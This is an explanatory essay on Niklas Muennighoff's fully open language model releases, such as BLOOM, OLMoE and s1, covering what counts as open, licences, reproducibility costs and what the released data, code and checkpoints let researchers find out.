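# Niklas Muennighoff's case for fully open models, data and research artifacts

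## What has Niklas Muennighoff released, and what counts as fully open?

Niklas Muennighoff is a researcher known for openly building language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. Most developers who call a model open publish little beyond the trained model, but the projects he has led usually also publish the text it learned from and the code used to train it. People disagree about how much developers should publish. Scientists want the materials so that they can study and rebuild the model, companies have commercial reasons to keep them private, and some safety researchers object to releasing capable models to the public at all.

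Muennighoff is from Munich, has a bachelor's degree in business administration from Peking University and is now a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. Knight-Hennessy Scholars, the fellowship programme that supports him there, credits him in its profile *Niklas Muennighoff* with leading two projects in particular, MTEB and OLMoE. MTEB is software for testing embeddings, the lists of numbers that computers use to compare the meanings of texts. OpenAI and Google use it, and it had over a million downloads in 2024. OLMoE is a language model that he built leading 23 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. He had earlier been an author on papers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for the public.

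The dblp bibliography lists thirty conference papers and sixty preprints by Niklas Muennighoff up to the end of 2025, most of them with many co-authors. The paper on OLMo, Ai2's main open model, has 43 authors, and the one on Dolma, the text collection used to train it, has 36. His name appears in the middle section of both author lists, which is roughly alphabetical. Such papers are good evidence that he took part in the work, but only weak evidence of his own views.

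### Degrees of openness

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer releases nothing else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Some developers also release training logs, which record settings, test scores and loss (the model's prediction error) during training, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through.

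In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) classify GPT and Gemini as closed-weight, and Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and many others as open-weight. They use the phrase "fully open-source" for eleven model families that also supply data and code, including BLOOM, StarCoder, Pythia and OLMo.

Other organisations define openness differently. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that people must be able to use, study, share and modify an AI system, and that weights alone do not let them. Its separate Open Source AI Definition includes requirements for data and code. The European Open Source AI Index sets no single threshold and scores data, weights, code, documentation and licences separately. Its introductory guide compares BLOOMZ, a BigScience model that Muennighoff led,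 with Meta's Llama 3.1. The makers of both models described them as open source, but the index rated their openness very differently.

### The releases

Muennighoff's first large project was BigScience, a collaboration that began with Hugging Face and French researchers in natural language processing and grew to more than 1,200 registered participants. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes its main product, a model with 176 billion weights. The group trained it for three and a half months on a French public supercomputer, using 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. The paper lists Muennighoff among 35 "major contributors" and again under prompt engineering, architecture, engineering, evaluation and broader impacts. The group put the model and code online, along with a chronicle of the training that reports every problem the group met.

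BLOOMZ was his own follow-up to BLOOM. He and his co-authors made it by training BLOOM further on a large mixture of tasks, and they trained mT5, an older Google model, the same way to make mT0. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022) links to twelve of the resulting models, from 300 million to 176 billion weights, and to xP3, the multilingual task data. The code is one of the six projects he pins to the top of his GitHub page.

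BigCode did for programming languages what BigScience had done for natural languages. Muennighoff is the fourth of many authors on its first large model, *StarCoder* (2023), and he led OctoPack, a project on teaching code models to follow instructions. The team put conditions on StarCoder's data that few web collections had. It ran a licence detector over public source code, kept only permissively licensed code, and let developers withdraw their work. The team admitted that the opt-out was incomplete because it applies to single repositories, so a copy of the same code in someone else's repository stays in the dataset.

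For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, none larger than about nine billion parameters, to measure what happens when a developer runs short of text and has to repeat it. They put the models and datasets from those runs online, and the release is more a record of the experiments than a product.

At Ai2 he co-authored OLMo and then led OLMoE. The news summary *How Open Are Open Models?* reports a Radboud University comparison in which OLMo 7B Instruct ranked first among language models, with twelve characteristics open and one partly open. It lost the last mark because it had no peer-reviewed paper at the time, though one has since appeared. The most recent release here is s1, a reasoning model that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues made at Stanford with partners elsewhere (*s1*, 2025).

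In the table below, a dash means that the status of an item is unconfirmed. It does not mean that the developers withheld it.

| Release | Institution | His role | Licence | Weights | Data | Code | Logs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | BigScience | Major contributor, one of 35 | RAIL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Training chronicle | – |
| BLOOMZ (2022) | BigScience | First author | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
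| StarCoder (2023) | BigCode | Co-author | OpenRAIL-M | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| OctoPack (2023) | BigCode | First author | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Data-constrained scaling (2023) | Hugging Face | First author | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| OLMo (2024) | Ai2 | Co-author, one of 43 | Recognised open-source licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| OLMoE (2024) | Ai2 | Proposed and led | Apache 2.0; ODC-By 1.0 for data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Every 5,000 steps |
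| s1 (2025) | Stanford and partners | One of four equal first authors | – | Yes | Fine-tuning data only | Yes | – | – |

The data and code entries for BLOOM and the StarCoder family follow the classification in Muennighoff and colleagues' *OLMoE*. This classification is generous because it has no middle grade for data that outsiders can get only in part or on request.

OLMoE is clearly the fullest release in the table. It includes a copy of the weights from every 5,000 steps of a single training run, or roughly 240 snapshots at about four million tokens a step (a token is a word or part of one). It is also the project he was most responsible for. He proposed it, ran the pretraining and wrote most of the paper.

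The licences on Muennighoff's releases seem to depend more on the institution than on him. BigScience and BigCode chose Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which let anyone use a model but forbid a list of harmful uses, while Ai2 chose ordinary open-source licences. In 2024, the same year as Ai2's OLMoE, Muennighoff also co-authored *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, and BigCode kept its OpenRAIL-M licence, with use restrictions, for that model. His releases suggest that he consistently publishes data and code but has no fixed position on whether a licence should restrict use.

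### The OLMoE scorecard

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which means it has many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. In an appendix to the *OLMoE* paper, Muennighoff and colleagues grade the openness of the other recent MoE models with public weights in four categories: model, data, code and logs. A tick means open, a cross means unavailable, and a warning mark means something in between. Since anyone could already download all of these models, the "model" grade reflects how open the licence is.

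| Entry | Model licence | Data | Code | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Open (Apache 2.0) | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| DBRX | Warning: custom licence with use restrictions | Unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| OpenMoE | Open (Apache 2.0) | Open (scripts to recreate it) | Open | Unavailable |
| OLMoE | Open (Apache 2.0) | Open (ODC-By 1.0) | Open (Apache 2.0) | Open (Apache 2.0) |

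OLMoE is the only model with four ticks. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, gets one tick and three crosses. Anyone may run it, change it and sell services built on it, but nobody outside the company can look up what data it was trained on. OpenMoE gets three ticks and a cross for logs. Its tick for data is lenient, because its makers supply scripts for rebuilding the dataset, and the result can differ from the original if the sources have changed.

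Of the twelve entries, eight have an open licence, two have both open data and open code, and one has logs. The authors chose these four headings themselves, and only their own model has logs, so its top place partly reflects their choice of headings. The individual grades are easy to check, though, because the appendix links to the licences and code repositories. Checkpoints are not one of the four headings, but the paper counts them in a separate chart.

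The appendix gives Databricks' model DBRX a warning mark because its custom licence restricts certain uses. By that standard, BLOOM and StarCoder should get the mark too, since they also have restrictions on use. The StarCoder licence forbids generating or spreading malware, including ransomware, and producing personal information to harm people. These restrictions are legally enforceable, and according to *StarCoder* they also apply to modified versions of the model and applications built on it. Yet the paper containing the appendix calls both models "fully open-source" in its review of earlier work.

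The two passages use "open-source" for different properties. In the review, "fully open-source" means that a release includes data and code as well as weights, while in the appendix "open-source" describes what the licence permits. BLOOM has only the first property and Mixtral only the second. The older definition of open-source software has ten conditions, listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), including a rule against discrimination by field of endeavour. A licence that bans writing malware breaks this rule, so no RAIL model is open source by that definition, whatever else its makers publish.

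It is therefore safer to use "fully open" only to describe what a release contains, and to state the licence separately. BLOOM, StarCoder and OLMoE are then all fully open models, but BLOOM and StarCoder have restrictive licences and OLMoE has a permissive one.

### Closed ingredients and a closed model

s1 raises a harder problem, because its makers did not train it from scratch. In the paper, Muennighoff and colleagues call it "fully open including weights, reasoning data, and code", and all three are public. The starting point, however, was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba whose weights are open and whose training data is not.

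The training data also depended on closed models. The researchers collected 59,029 questions from sixteen sources and had Google's Gemini write its reasoning and an answer for each. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. Removing failed and badly formatted items left 51,581 questions. Two Qwen models attempted these, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the attempts. The researchers dropped any question that either Qwen model could solve, because it was too easy, which left 24,496. Claude sorted these by subject, and the researchers drew the final 1,000 from the sorted pool, favouring questions with long reasoning.

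Anyone can repeat the last stage of training, which took 26 minutes on sixteen graphics processors. Nobody outside Alibaba can find out what data Qwen was trained on before that, so outsiders trying to tell whether a skill came from the 1,000 examples or from Qwen's original training can inspect only the examples. A copy of Gemini's answers also doesn't show how Gemini produced them. The s1 paper's results table lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct under "open weights" and s1 under "open weights and open data", but the data is open only for the 1,000 examples, not for the far larger body of text used to train Qwen. By the standard of *OLMoE*, s1 is an openly documented addition to an open-weight model.

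There is a fair case for s1's use of closed ingredients. The project's purpose was to find the simplest recipe that would work with minimal resources, and training a model of that size from scratch would have defeated that purpose. The paper also lists every closed ingredient, so the objection is only to calling s1 "fully" open.

By 2026 Muennighoff was also working on a commercial model, Composer 2, which writes and edits software inside Cursor's coding tool. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists him in the research team. Cursor describes its methods at some length, including the formula it uses to penalise the model for spending too long on easy tasks. It has also published some of its kernels, the low-level programs that make graphics processors run efficiently. The report does not announce a release of the model's weights or training data. The headline result comes from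 CursorBench, an internal test that Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions.

Composer 2 nonetheless depends on another company's open weights. Cursor compared three downloadable models, all of which it calls "open-source", and chose Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as the base for its own training. Cursor did not release the weights of the improved version.

Muennighoff does not work only on open models, but his inclusion in the list of contributors doesn't show that he has changed his mind about openness. The list doesn't give individual roles, and he may have had no say in what Cursor published.

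### Full openness in 2026

Open weights are now common. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, had open weights in August 2026. Permissive licences are fairly common too. The Open Source Initiative has approved the licences of half of the ten most used models in Mozilla's report. But none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined that August supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The OLMoE scorecard showed a similar pattern two years earlier, with open licences much more common than open data.

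Mozilla's count of zero covers only sixteen prominent models. In its introduction, Mozilla praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with weights, data and training code. That model, Apertus, appears in the August 2026 edition of the European Open Source AI Index along with Ai2's Olmo 3 and BLOOMZ, which was almost four years old by then. The three models came from a public consortium, a non-profit laboratory and a volunteer collaboration that used a state-owned supercomputer. None of these groups has to support itself by selling access to a model.

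## Why do his papers say that releasing weights is not enough?

Open weights are now easy to get, so the case for full openness depends on what releasing everything else adds. Muennighoff's papers argue that outsiders need data and code to explain a model's behaviour, and that there is more to explain in mixture-of-experts models than in ordinary ones. They also argue that secret methods make people repeat each other's work, that test scores mean little without the details of the test, and that openness spreads the benefits of the technology. The longest arguments are in the OLMo and Dolma papers, which he co-authored but did not lead.

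These arguments depend on different kinds of checks. Some only require that outsiders can inspect the released files, for instance by searching the training text for a phrase. Others require a rerun, in which someone trains the model again from the developer's own data and code. A third kind of check is to repeat a study independently, with new code and perhaps new data, to see whether the finding holds outside the original set-up. This depends more on a good description of the study than on the original files.

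Supporters of the general argument outside Muennighoff's circle include Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. In his October 2026 essay *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht credits much of the field's progress to "frictionless reproducibility", the statistician David Donoho's name for a culture of shared tasks, code and benchmarks. He compares a model released only as weights to an exe file, a program that people can run without seeing its source code, and he wants developers to publish their code, data and process too. The comparison is a little unfair, since people can train downloaded weights further and can't easily alter an exe file, but people can't tell from either one how it was made. Recht's history is less convincing for recent years. He says the technology is more amazing than he ever imagined it could be, and much of that progress came after the leading developers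 stopped sharing. Closed development can evidently be fast, so the stronger reason for openness is that outsiders can understand and check the results.

### Explaining a model's behaviour

In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers need full access to a model to study its strengths, weaknesses, biases and risks. In *Dolma*, the companion paper on the training text, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) report that models do better on tasks that resemble their training text. Someone who can't see that text therefore can't easily tell whether a model has a general skill or has just seen similar text. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues add that the text may contain social biases that users should know about. They also list several kinds of research that need the data, including work on whether a model has memorised passages, whether test questions got into its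 training text, and which documents led to a particular answer.

s1 is an example of the problem, since Qwen's training data is private. Its authors suggest that Qwen had already met large amounts of reasoning in that data, and that their 1,000 examples merely activated the ability, but they could not check.

Public data alone would not have settled the question. Dolma has more than four billion documents, which its makers say is too many for anyone to inspect by hand. Finding a relevant passage through a search shows only that the model could have learned from it. To show that the passage mattered, researchers have to train one model with it and another without it. Soldaini and colleagues chose Dolma's filters this way. They trained models of 1.2 billion weights on up to 150 billion tokens, changed one decision about the data at a time and compared the results.

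The OLMo release lets researchers inspect the model's training and rerun it. It includes tools for reconstructing the order of the training data, so a researcher can look up which data the model was trained on at any step. The team also trained the model on two clusters, one with AMD chips and one with Nvidia chips. The batch sizes differed slightly, but after two trillion tokens the two models performed almost identically on the team's tests, so a rerun can evidently be informative without matching every detail. However, Groeneveld and colleagues did not provide extensive logs of the runs that failed.

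A good paper and the weights are enough to answer many questions about a model. Anyone with the weights can measure how often the model gives toxic answers, or study which of its parts respond to which words. But researchers also need the training data to find out why the model turned out that way.

### The extra choices in mixture-of-experts models

In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff and colleagues say that MoE models need more openness than ordinary "dense" models, which use all their weights on every token. In each layer of an MoE model, a small component called the router scores the experts (the sub-networks) for every token. Only the experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

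output(x) = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k experts with the highest scores

Here x is the layer's input for one token, r(x) is the router's list of scores, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Each OLMoE layer has 64 experts and uses eight per token, so only 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion weights are active at a time.

Building the mixture-of-experts model required decisions that a dense model doesn't, including how many experts to have, how large to make them, whether one expert should process every token, and how to match tokens with experts. Training also included two penalties, one to discourage the router from overusing a few experts and another to discourage very large scores.

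The argument is right about the number of decisions, but some of them are visible in the weights. Anyone who downloads an MoE model can count its experts. The weights do not record the penalties used in training or the alternatives that the developers tried and dropped, and nobody can tell from them whether 64 small experts work better than a few large ones. The OLMoE team answered such questions by training comparison models. Other developers can use the answers without downloading the training data, as long as the team publishes its experiments and settings.

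OLMoE uses many small experts, a useful idea that came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released papers and weights but not the training data. DeepSeek also recommended a shared expert that processes every token, but Muennighoff's team tested this and found that it did not help. The team could borrow one idea and test the other without DeepSeek's training data, but to find out why the two teams got different results, someone would probably have to rerun DeepSeek's experiment with its data and code.

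### Secret methods and duplicated work

The s1 paper starts with OpenAI's o1, which gave better answers when it spent more computation on a question, an effect known as test-time scaling. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, but did not share the method. Other groups tried to reproduce o1 with search algorithms, several models working together and other techniques. DeepSeek's R1 matched o1's performance, but Muennighoff and colleagues say that none of the attempts had openly reproduced clear test-time scaling. Their impact statement criticises both o1 and R1 for a lack of transparency, although R1's weights were public.

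Groeneveld and colleagues also want to reduce duplicated work, but they point to the money and energy people save by building on OLMo instead of training their own model from scratch. Weights alone provide most of that saving, so it doesn't require a fully open model. The o1 case doesn't require one either, because the groups trying to reproduce o1 were all searching for a method, and a clear description from OpenAI would have spared them much of the search, even without its data.

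Some of the duplicated work was also useful. The s1 team looked for the simplest method that would work and found one very unlike OpenAI's. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 examples and, when it stopped reasoning too early, added the word "Wait" to make it continue. They might not have looked for this method if OpenAI had published its own.

R1 was also useful to Muennighoff's own project, s1. The notes to his March 2025 podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Inside s1* (2025), mention distillation from R1 as well as from Gemini. They also list the open-sourcing of s1 as a topic, but they are a short summary and do not quote his reasons for it.

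Companies can reply that disclosure helps their competitors, and s1 suggests that they are right. After training on 1,000 of Gemini's worked answers, it solved 17 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics contest, and Gemini solved 18. A rival that can get this far with a model's answers could presumably get further with its data and code. Recht calls the companies' argument "specious" but does not explain why. A better response is that secrecy gave OpenAI only limited protection, since DeepSeek matched o1 without being told how it worked. Even so, the papers show what science gains from disclosure but offer few reasons for a company to accept the competitive disadvantage. This question is less pressing for Ai2, which is a non-profit.

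### Making test scores comparable

The same model can get very different scores on the same test. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, scores 69.5% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in the OLMo paper and 84.0% in the OLMoE paper. One difference is that the OLMo team gave the model no worked examples before each question, while the OLMoE team gave it five. This 14.5-point gap is much larger than Llama 2 7B's lead over OLMo 7B in the OLMo paper, which averages 1.2 points over eight tests. A reader who compared one model's score from the first paper with another model's score from the second could easily rank them wrongly.

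Reproducing a model's scores also depends on knowing the scoring method. For multiple-choice questions, Groeneveld and colleagues ranked the possible answers by how probable OLMo found them. Long answers tend to be less probable simply because they contain more tokens, and evaluators can adjust for this in several ways. The team adjusted for the number of tokens on three tests, made a different correction on another three, and made none on the other two. These choices are reasonable, but nobody could reproduce the scores without knowing them.

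Muennighoff has worked on this problem as a co-author of the evaluation harness, a widely used program for running language-model tests, and of *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). The s1 team built its evaluation on the harness. He also led MTEB, which gives developers of embeddings a common set of tests.

Closed models are harder to test even with public software. When the s1 team tried to evaluate Gemini through Google's API, an error kept interrupting the run. They entered the 30 contest problems by hand on Gemini's website but skipped two larger tests, with 500 and 198 questions, so their results table has gaps for Gemini.

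To compare models' scores, people need public test code and settings, and some way of running the models. They do not usually need the training data, except to check for contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions in training and so scores better than it should. The OLMo team removed training documents that overlapped with Paloma, one of its tests, and outsiders can check this because the data is public. People know that some test questions were in Llama 2's training data because Meta reported it.

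Ai2 developed its models partly out of distrust of published scores. Hanna Hajishirzi, the Ai2 research director who oversaw OLMoE, told Nicoud in *Trustworthy AI* that her team had doubted the scores some companies reported and wanted to be sure they did not come from selectively chosen tests.

### Spreading access and benefits

*OLMoE* makes this argument only briefly. Muennighoff and colleagues write that data and code, as well as weights, are key to "distributing their benefits broadly", and they cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose. Their introduction is more about cost. Many academics and open-source developers can't afford to build or run the best models, and the largest Llama 3 model generates only about 100 tokens a second even on sixteen high-end graphics processors.

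People need only the weights and a permissive licence to use a model, and it helps if the model is small and efficient. Hajishirzi told Nicoud that Ai2 had made an app that runs its language model on a phone. The data and code matter to the smaller group of people who want to train their own models. The OLMo team hopes, for example, that others will use its tools to build models in languages besides English.

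Those people also need computing power, which a release can't supply. Recht thinks open projects can find enough willing people and lawful data, and that computing power is the hard part. He names Marin and Ai2 as the only truly open efforts he knows of and calls them "vastly under-resourced". He also tells readers that an open-weight model is probably good enough for 99% of their work. If he is right, weights already provide most of the access ordinary users want.

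### Copyright and consent

Publishing training data lets authors search it for their own work, which exposes the developer to complaints that a closed developer can more easily avoid. Recht believes companies hide their data for this reason. In his view, they trained on illegally acquired text, and their secrecy shows that they don't believe their own claims of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. But secrecy doesn't necessarily show this, because a company could expect to win in court and still prefer not to be sued.

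Because it was working in the open, the Dolma team took legal advice and changed its data. It left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of several copyright cases, although Meta had used it to train the first LLaMA. It also masked email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and deleted documents that contained many of them. Soldaini and colleagues accept that Dolma's web pages may still include copyrighted text, since no available tool could reliably find it all. When they wrote in early 2024, the law on training with such text was largely unsettled.

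These precautions make it less certain that an open developer's findings hold for closed models. One aim of Dolma was to resemble the data companies use to train closed models, so that findings from it would apply to them. But those companies also train on text that Ai2 could not obtain or was not free to redistribute.

Letting people withdraw their data also makes a model's training harder to reproduce. Dolma's code came from The Stack, a BigCode dataset from which programmers can withdraw their work. If someone does so after a model has trained on that work, the current public dataset no longer matches the model's training data. BigCode could keep the old version available for exact reruns, but then it would still be distributing code that the programmer had asked it to remove. Ai2 promised a similar removal tool for Dolma, and Soldaini and colleagues say they would compromise on reproducibility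 where the data could cause significant harm to individuals.

To support the claim that research needs training data, *OLMoE* cites two studies that Muennighoff co-authored. One audits dataset licences and attribution, and the other, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), is about what its subtitle calls "The Rapid Decline of the AI Data Commons".

Removing data from an open dataset harms exact reruns much more than it harms other uses. Researchers can still inspect everything that remains, and a few missing repositories should make little difference to an independent repeat, which may use different data anyway.

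## What have open data, code and checkpoints let researchers find out?

If publishing data, code and checkpoints helps science as much as Muennighoff claims in his papers, researchers should have made findings that were impossible with the weights alone. His own projects offer several candidates, and we can work out which files each finding needed. But his teams would have had their own files without publishing them, so their papers can only show that such files are useful. Findings by people who used files they had not made are better evidence that publication mattered.

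### How early OLMoE's experts settle

Ai2 trained OLMoE on 5.1 trillion tokens. The model has 6.9 billion weights and uses 1.3 billion of them on each token. It scored 54.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Llama 2 7B, which needs six to seven times as much computation per token, scored 46.2%, and the newer Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.9%. Anyone can check these scores with the weights and the test settings.

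Studying how the model developed takes more. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how early in training the router settles on which eight of the 64 experts in a layer process each token. They ran a sample of web text through a checkpoint from partway through training and through the final model. For each token, they counted how many of the eight experts were the same in both. The average share is the router saturation:

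saturation(t) = average over all tokens of |E(t) ∩ E(T)| / 8

Here E(t) is the set of experts that a token goes to at checkpoint t, and E(T) is the set it goes to in the final model. A token with six of its eight experts matching scores 75%. The baseline is 12.5%, the average score under random assignment.

After 5,000 steps of training, saturation had already reached about 60% in some layers, and 40% of the way through training it reached about 80%. The top-scoring expert for each token took longer to settle than the full group of eight experts. Later layers settled sooner than earlier ones, and the first layer was much the slowest. That may explain DeepSeek's earlier decision to leave experts out of the first layer of its own model because the load there was slow to even out. While assignments keep changing, one expert can suddenly receive far more tokens than the rest.

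Nobody could measure any of this from the final weights. The paper compares only four of the roughly 240 public checkpoints with the final model, so other researchers could use the rest to fill in most of the curve. They could also clear up a small inconsistency. The paper equates 5,000 steps with 1% of pretraining, but 5,000 steps is about 20 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the total. Repeating the measurement on the public checkpoints would show whether the percentage is imprecise or the measurement came from a later checkpoint.

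Vocabulary specialization, another of the paper's measurements, needs only a model's weights and some text to run through them. It is the share of a given token's occurrences that go to one particular expert. The most specialized expert the authors describe averaged about 90% and handled many characters from non-Latin scripts, such as Cyrillic and Devanagari. The authors could also measure vocabulary specialization in Mixtral, even though its training data and code are private.

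The OLMoE team also compared how OLMoE and Mixtral divide text among their experts by subject. One expert in OLMoE's first layer processed nearly all the tokens from scientific papers, where an even division would have given it 12.5%. Mixtral's experts stayed close to an even share on every kind of text. The team suspects that Mixtral's experts all started as copies of one dense model and remained similar. The weights are enough to establish the difference between the two models, but testing the explanation on Mixtral would require training it again from a different starting point, and Mistral has not published the means to do that. The OLMoE team could only run a similar experiment of its own, in which a model trained from scratch eventually overtook one built from a dense model.

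The logs are useful mainly for experiments that went badly. The team compared two ways of setting the weights before training starts, and the runs looked much the same until one began to diverge at about 450 billion tokens, so a shorter test would have missed the problem. The team also changed OLMo's normalization method and a constant in its optimizer, and both changes improved results. The paper links to public logs for these comparisons.

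### How often a model can reread its data

When Muennighoff and colleagues began their 2023 study of data-constrained scaling, developers trained most large language models on each document only once. To find out how much repetition hurts performance, the team trained about 400 models on subsets of C4, a collection of web text, varying the amount of text and the number of passes over it.

They summarized the results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text:

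D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that the team estimated from its runs to be about 15. By this formula, four passes over a dataset are equivalent to one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen passes are equivalent to about 10.5 times as much. The equivalent amount can't exceed sixteen times the size of the dataset, however many passes are made.

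The formula matches the experiments when a model makes only a few passes over the data. A model with 8.7 billion weights that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model given 178 billion fresh tokens. With many passes, the formula underestimates the loss of runs that went wrong partway through, as happened with 44 passes.

The study also changed the advice on model size. The usual rule then, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, was to increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The team found that when text is scarce, it is better to train a smaller model for more passes. With 25 billion tokens and a fixed amount of computation, a model with 27% fewer weights than the Chinchilla rule recommended reached a lower loss.

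Developers can apply these results from the paper alone. The OLMoE team did so a year later, training on 5.13 trillion tokens from a 4.06-trillion-token dataset, or about 1.3 passes, and citing the 2023 study to support the repetition. If the formula holds for OLMoE, the repetition wasted only about 0.2% of the training tokens. This extrapolates from dense models trained on at most 900 billion tokens.

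For OLMoE's training text, the team needed the actual files from existing datasets. About 95% of the text came from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages. Another 101 billion tokens were code from the StarCoder dataset, which the team filtered again, for instance by dropping files from repositories with fewer than two stars on GitHub. If the makers of those datasets had published only models and papers, the OLMoE team would have had to collect and clean the text itself.

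*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which compares formulas for predicting a model's loss, uses 324 results from the 2023 study. It describes them as the only public set of this kind in which models repeat their data. The results came from a list of final losses in a notebook in the study's code repository, so reusing them didn't require the weights of 400 models or their training data. A company could publish such a list without releasing a model or a dataset, although the list would reveal something about how well the company's methods work.

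The individual results also revealed a weakness that a fitted curve would have hidden. Of the 232 combinations of model size, data and training length, 214 have results from only one run. When the team trained more than one model with the same settings, the losses usually agreed closely, but in three cases they differed by 0.17 to 0.36 nats (the unit of loss), as much as the errors of the formulas being compared. *Practical Scaling Laws* therefore warns against treating the averages in those three cases as precise.

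### What s1 found with 1,000 examples

s1 was much cheaper to make, and its central claims are easier for outsiders to test. Muennighoff and colleagues controlled the length of the fine-tuned model's reasoning with a method they call budget forcing. To cut reasoning short, the software inserts the marker that ends it, followed by "Final Answer:". To extend it, the software blocks that marker before adding "Wait". In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After "Wait" it rereads the question and finds three.

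The main test was AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest. MATH500 is a set of 500 other competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions. The table below gives scores as percentages, with the number of AIME24 problems solved in brackets.

| Model | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7 (8) | 84.0 | 49.0 |
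| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0 (15) | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7 (17) | 93.0 | 59.6 |

The paper's abstract reports that the last step raised the AIME24 score from 50% to 57%, which is two more problems out of 30. Fine-tuning had already added seven. The gain of two could easily be luck, though scores on the other two tests also rose slightly. Scores levelled off once the software had added "Wait" six times, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

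The paper's graphs make the effect of longer reasoning look stronger than this, because they also include runs in which the software cut the model off after 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. A model naturally does worse when it has to answer before it has finished. Only the last few points show what happens when the model reasons for longer than it otherwise would. *It's Not That Simple* (2025), an analysis by an outside researcher, similarly attributes most of the scaling to the cut-offs, and finds that adding "Wait" can leave a model switching back and forth between answers.

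The result on choosing examples is more convincing. When the team picked 1,000 examples at random, or picked only for length or only for variety, the model did about 30% worse on AIME24 on average. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.

Outsiders need the weights to test the claim about budget forcing, because they have to block a particular token while the model generates text, and they need the examples to test the claim about how those were chosen. Neither test requires Qwen's private training data, so an open-weight base model was enough for this work.

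In early 2025, s1 scored higher on AIME24 than OpenAI's o1-preview (44.6%) but lower than DeepSeek's R1 (79.8%). The best reasoning models of late 2026 are far ahead of all three.

### The cost of checking

Ai2 trained OLMoE on 256 Nvidia H100 chips for about ten days, while s1's training took 26 minutes on 16 of them. The figures below are the number of chips multiplied by the hours of training. The second row is an estimate that assumes the last 100 billion tokens took as much chip time per token as the rest.

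| Work to repeat | H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|
| OLMoE, all of pretraining | about 61,000 |
| OLMoE, last 100 billion tokens only, from a public checkpoint | about 1,200 |
| OLMoE, instruction and preference tuning | about 1,500 |
| s1, fine-tuning | about 7 |

By these figures, a full rerun of OLMoE takes nearly 9,000 times as much compute as a rerun of s1. The comparison understates the compute behind s1, because its seven hours leave out training Qwen, which took far more, and generating Gemini's answers. OLMoE's total leaves out the experiments that led to its design.

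Although OLMoE is fully open, only people with a large cluster can reproduce it. Very few university groups could devote 61,000 chip-hours to checking someone else's model, so for most of them OLMoE is reproducible only in principle. That still has some value, since a company or a national laboratory could do the work if an important result were in doubt.

Most questions about OLMoE don't require a full rerun, however. Measuring router saturation only requires running a small sample of text through some checkpoints, and searching the training data or reading the logs requires no training. A rerun is needed mainly to find out whether the results depend on chance. Earlier work on OpenMoE also found that routing settles early, but the saturation figures for OLMoE come from one run of one model, and a second run might give somewhat different numbers.

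Checkpoints also let researchers restart training near the end and change only what comes after. Ai2's update to OLMoE suggests the final stage is worth studying. For the January 2025 version, the team kept the original data mix for the first stage but used a more carefully chosen mix for the last 100 billion tokens. The average score on ten tests rose from 71.1 to 72.7. An outside group could try its own final mix with about 2% of the compute used for pretraining.

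### Studies by outsiders

Ai2 said in an announcement on 30 November 2026 that independent researchers had used its releases to find unintended behaviours in models, gaps in the models' medical knowledge, the origins of their reasoning and their reuse of human-written text.

Ai2 has an obvious stake in this list, and the four items are not equally good evidence for full openness. Researchers can find odd behaviour or missing medical knowledge by questioning any model they have access to. Tracing where a model's reasoning came from would be much harder without the data or intermediate checkpoints. To show that a model is reusing someone's writing, researchers need text to compare its output with, and the training data is the best source.

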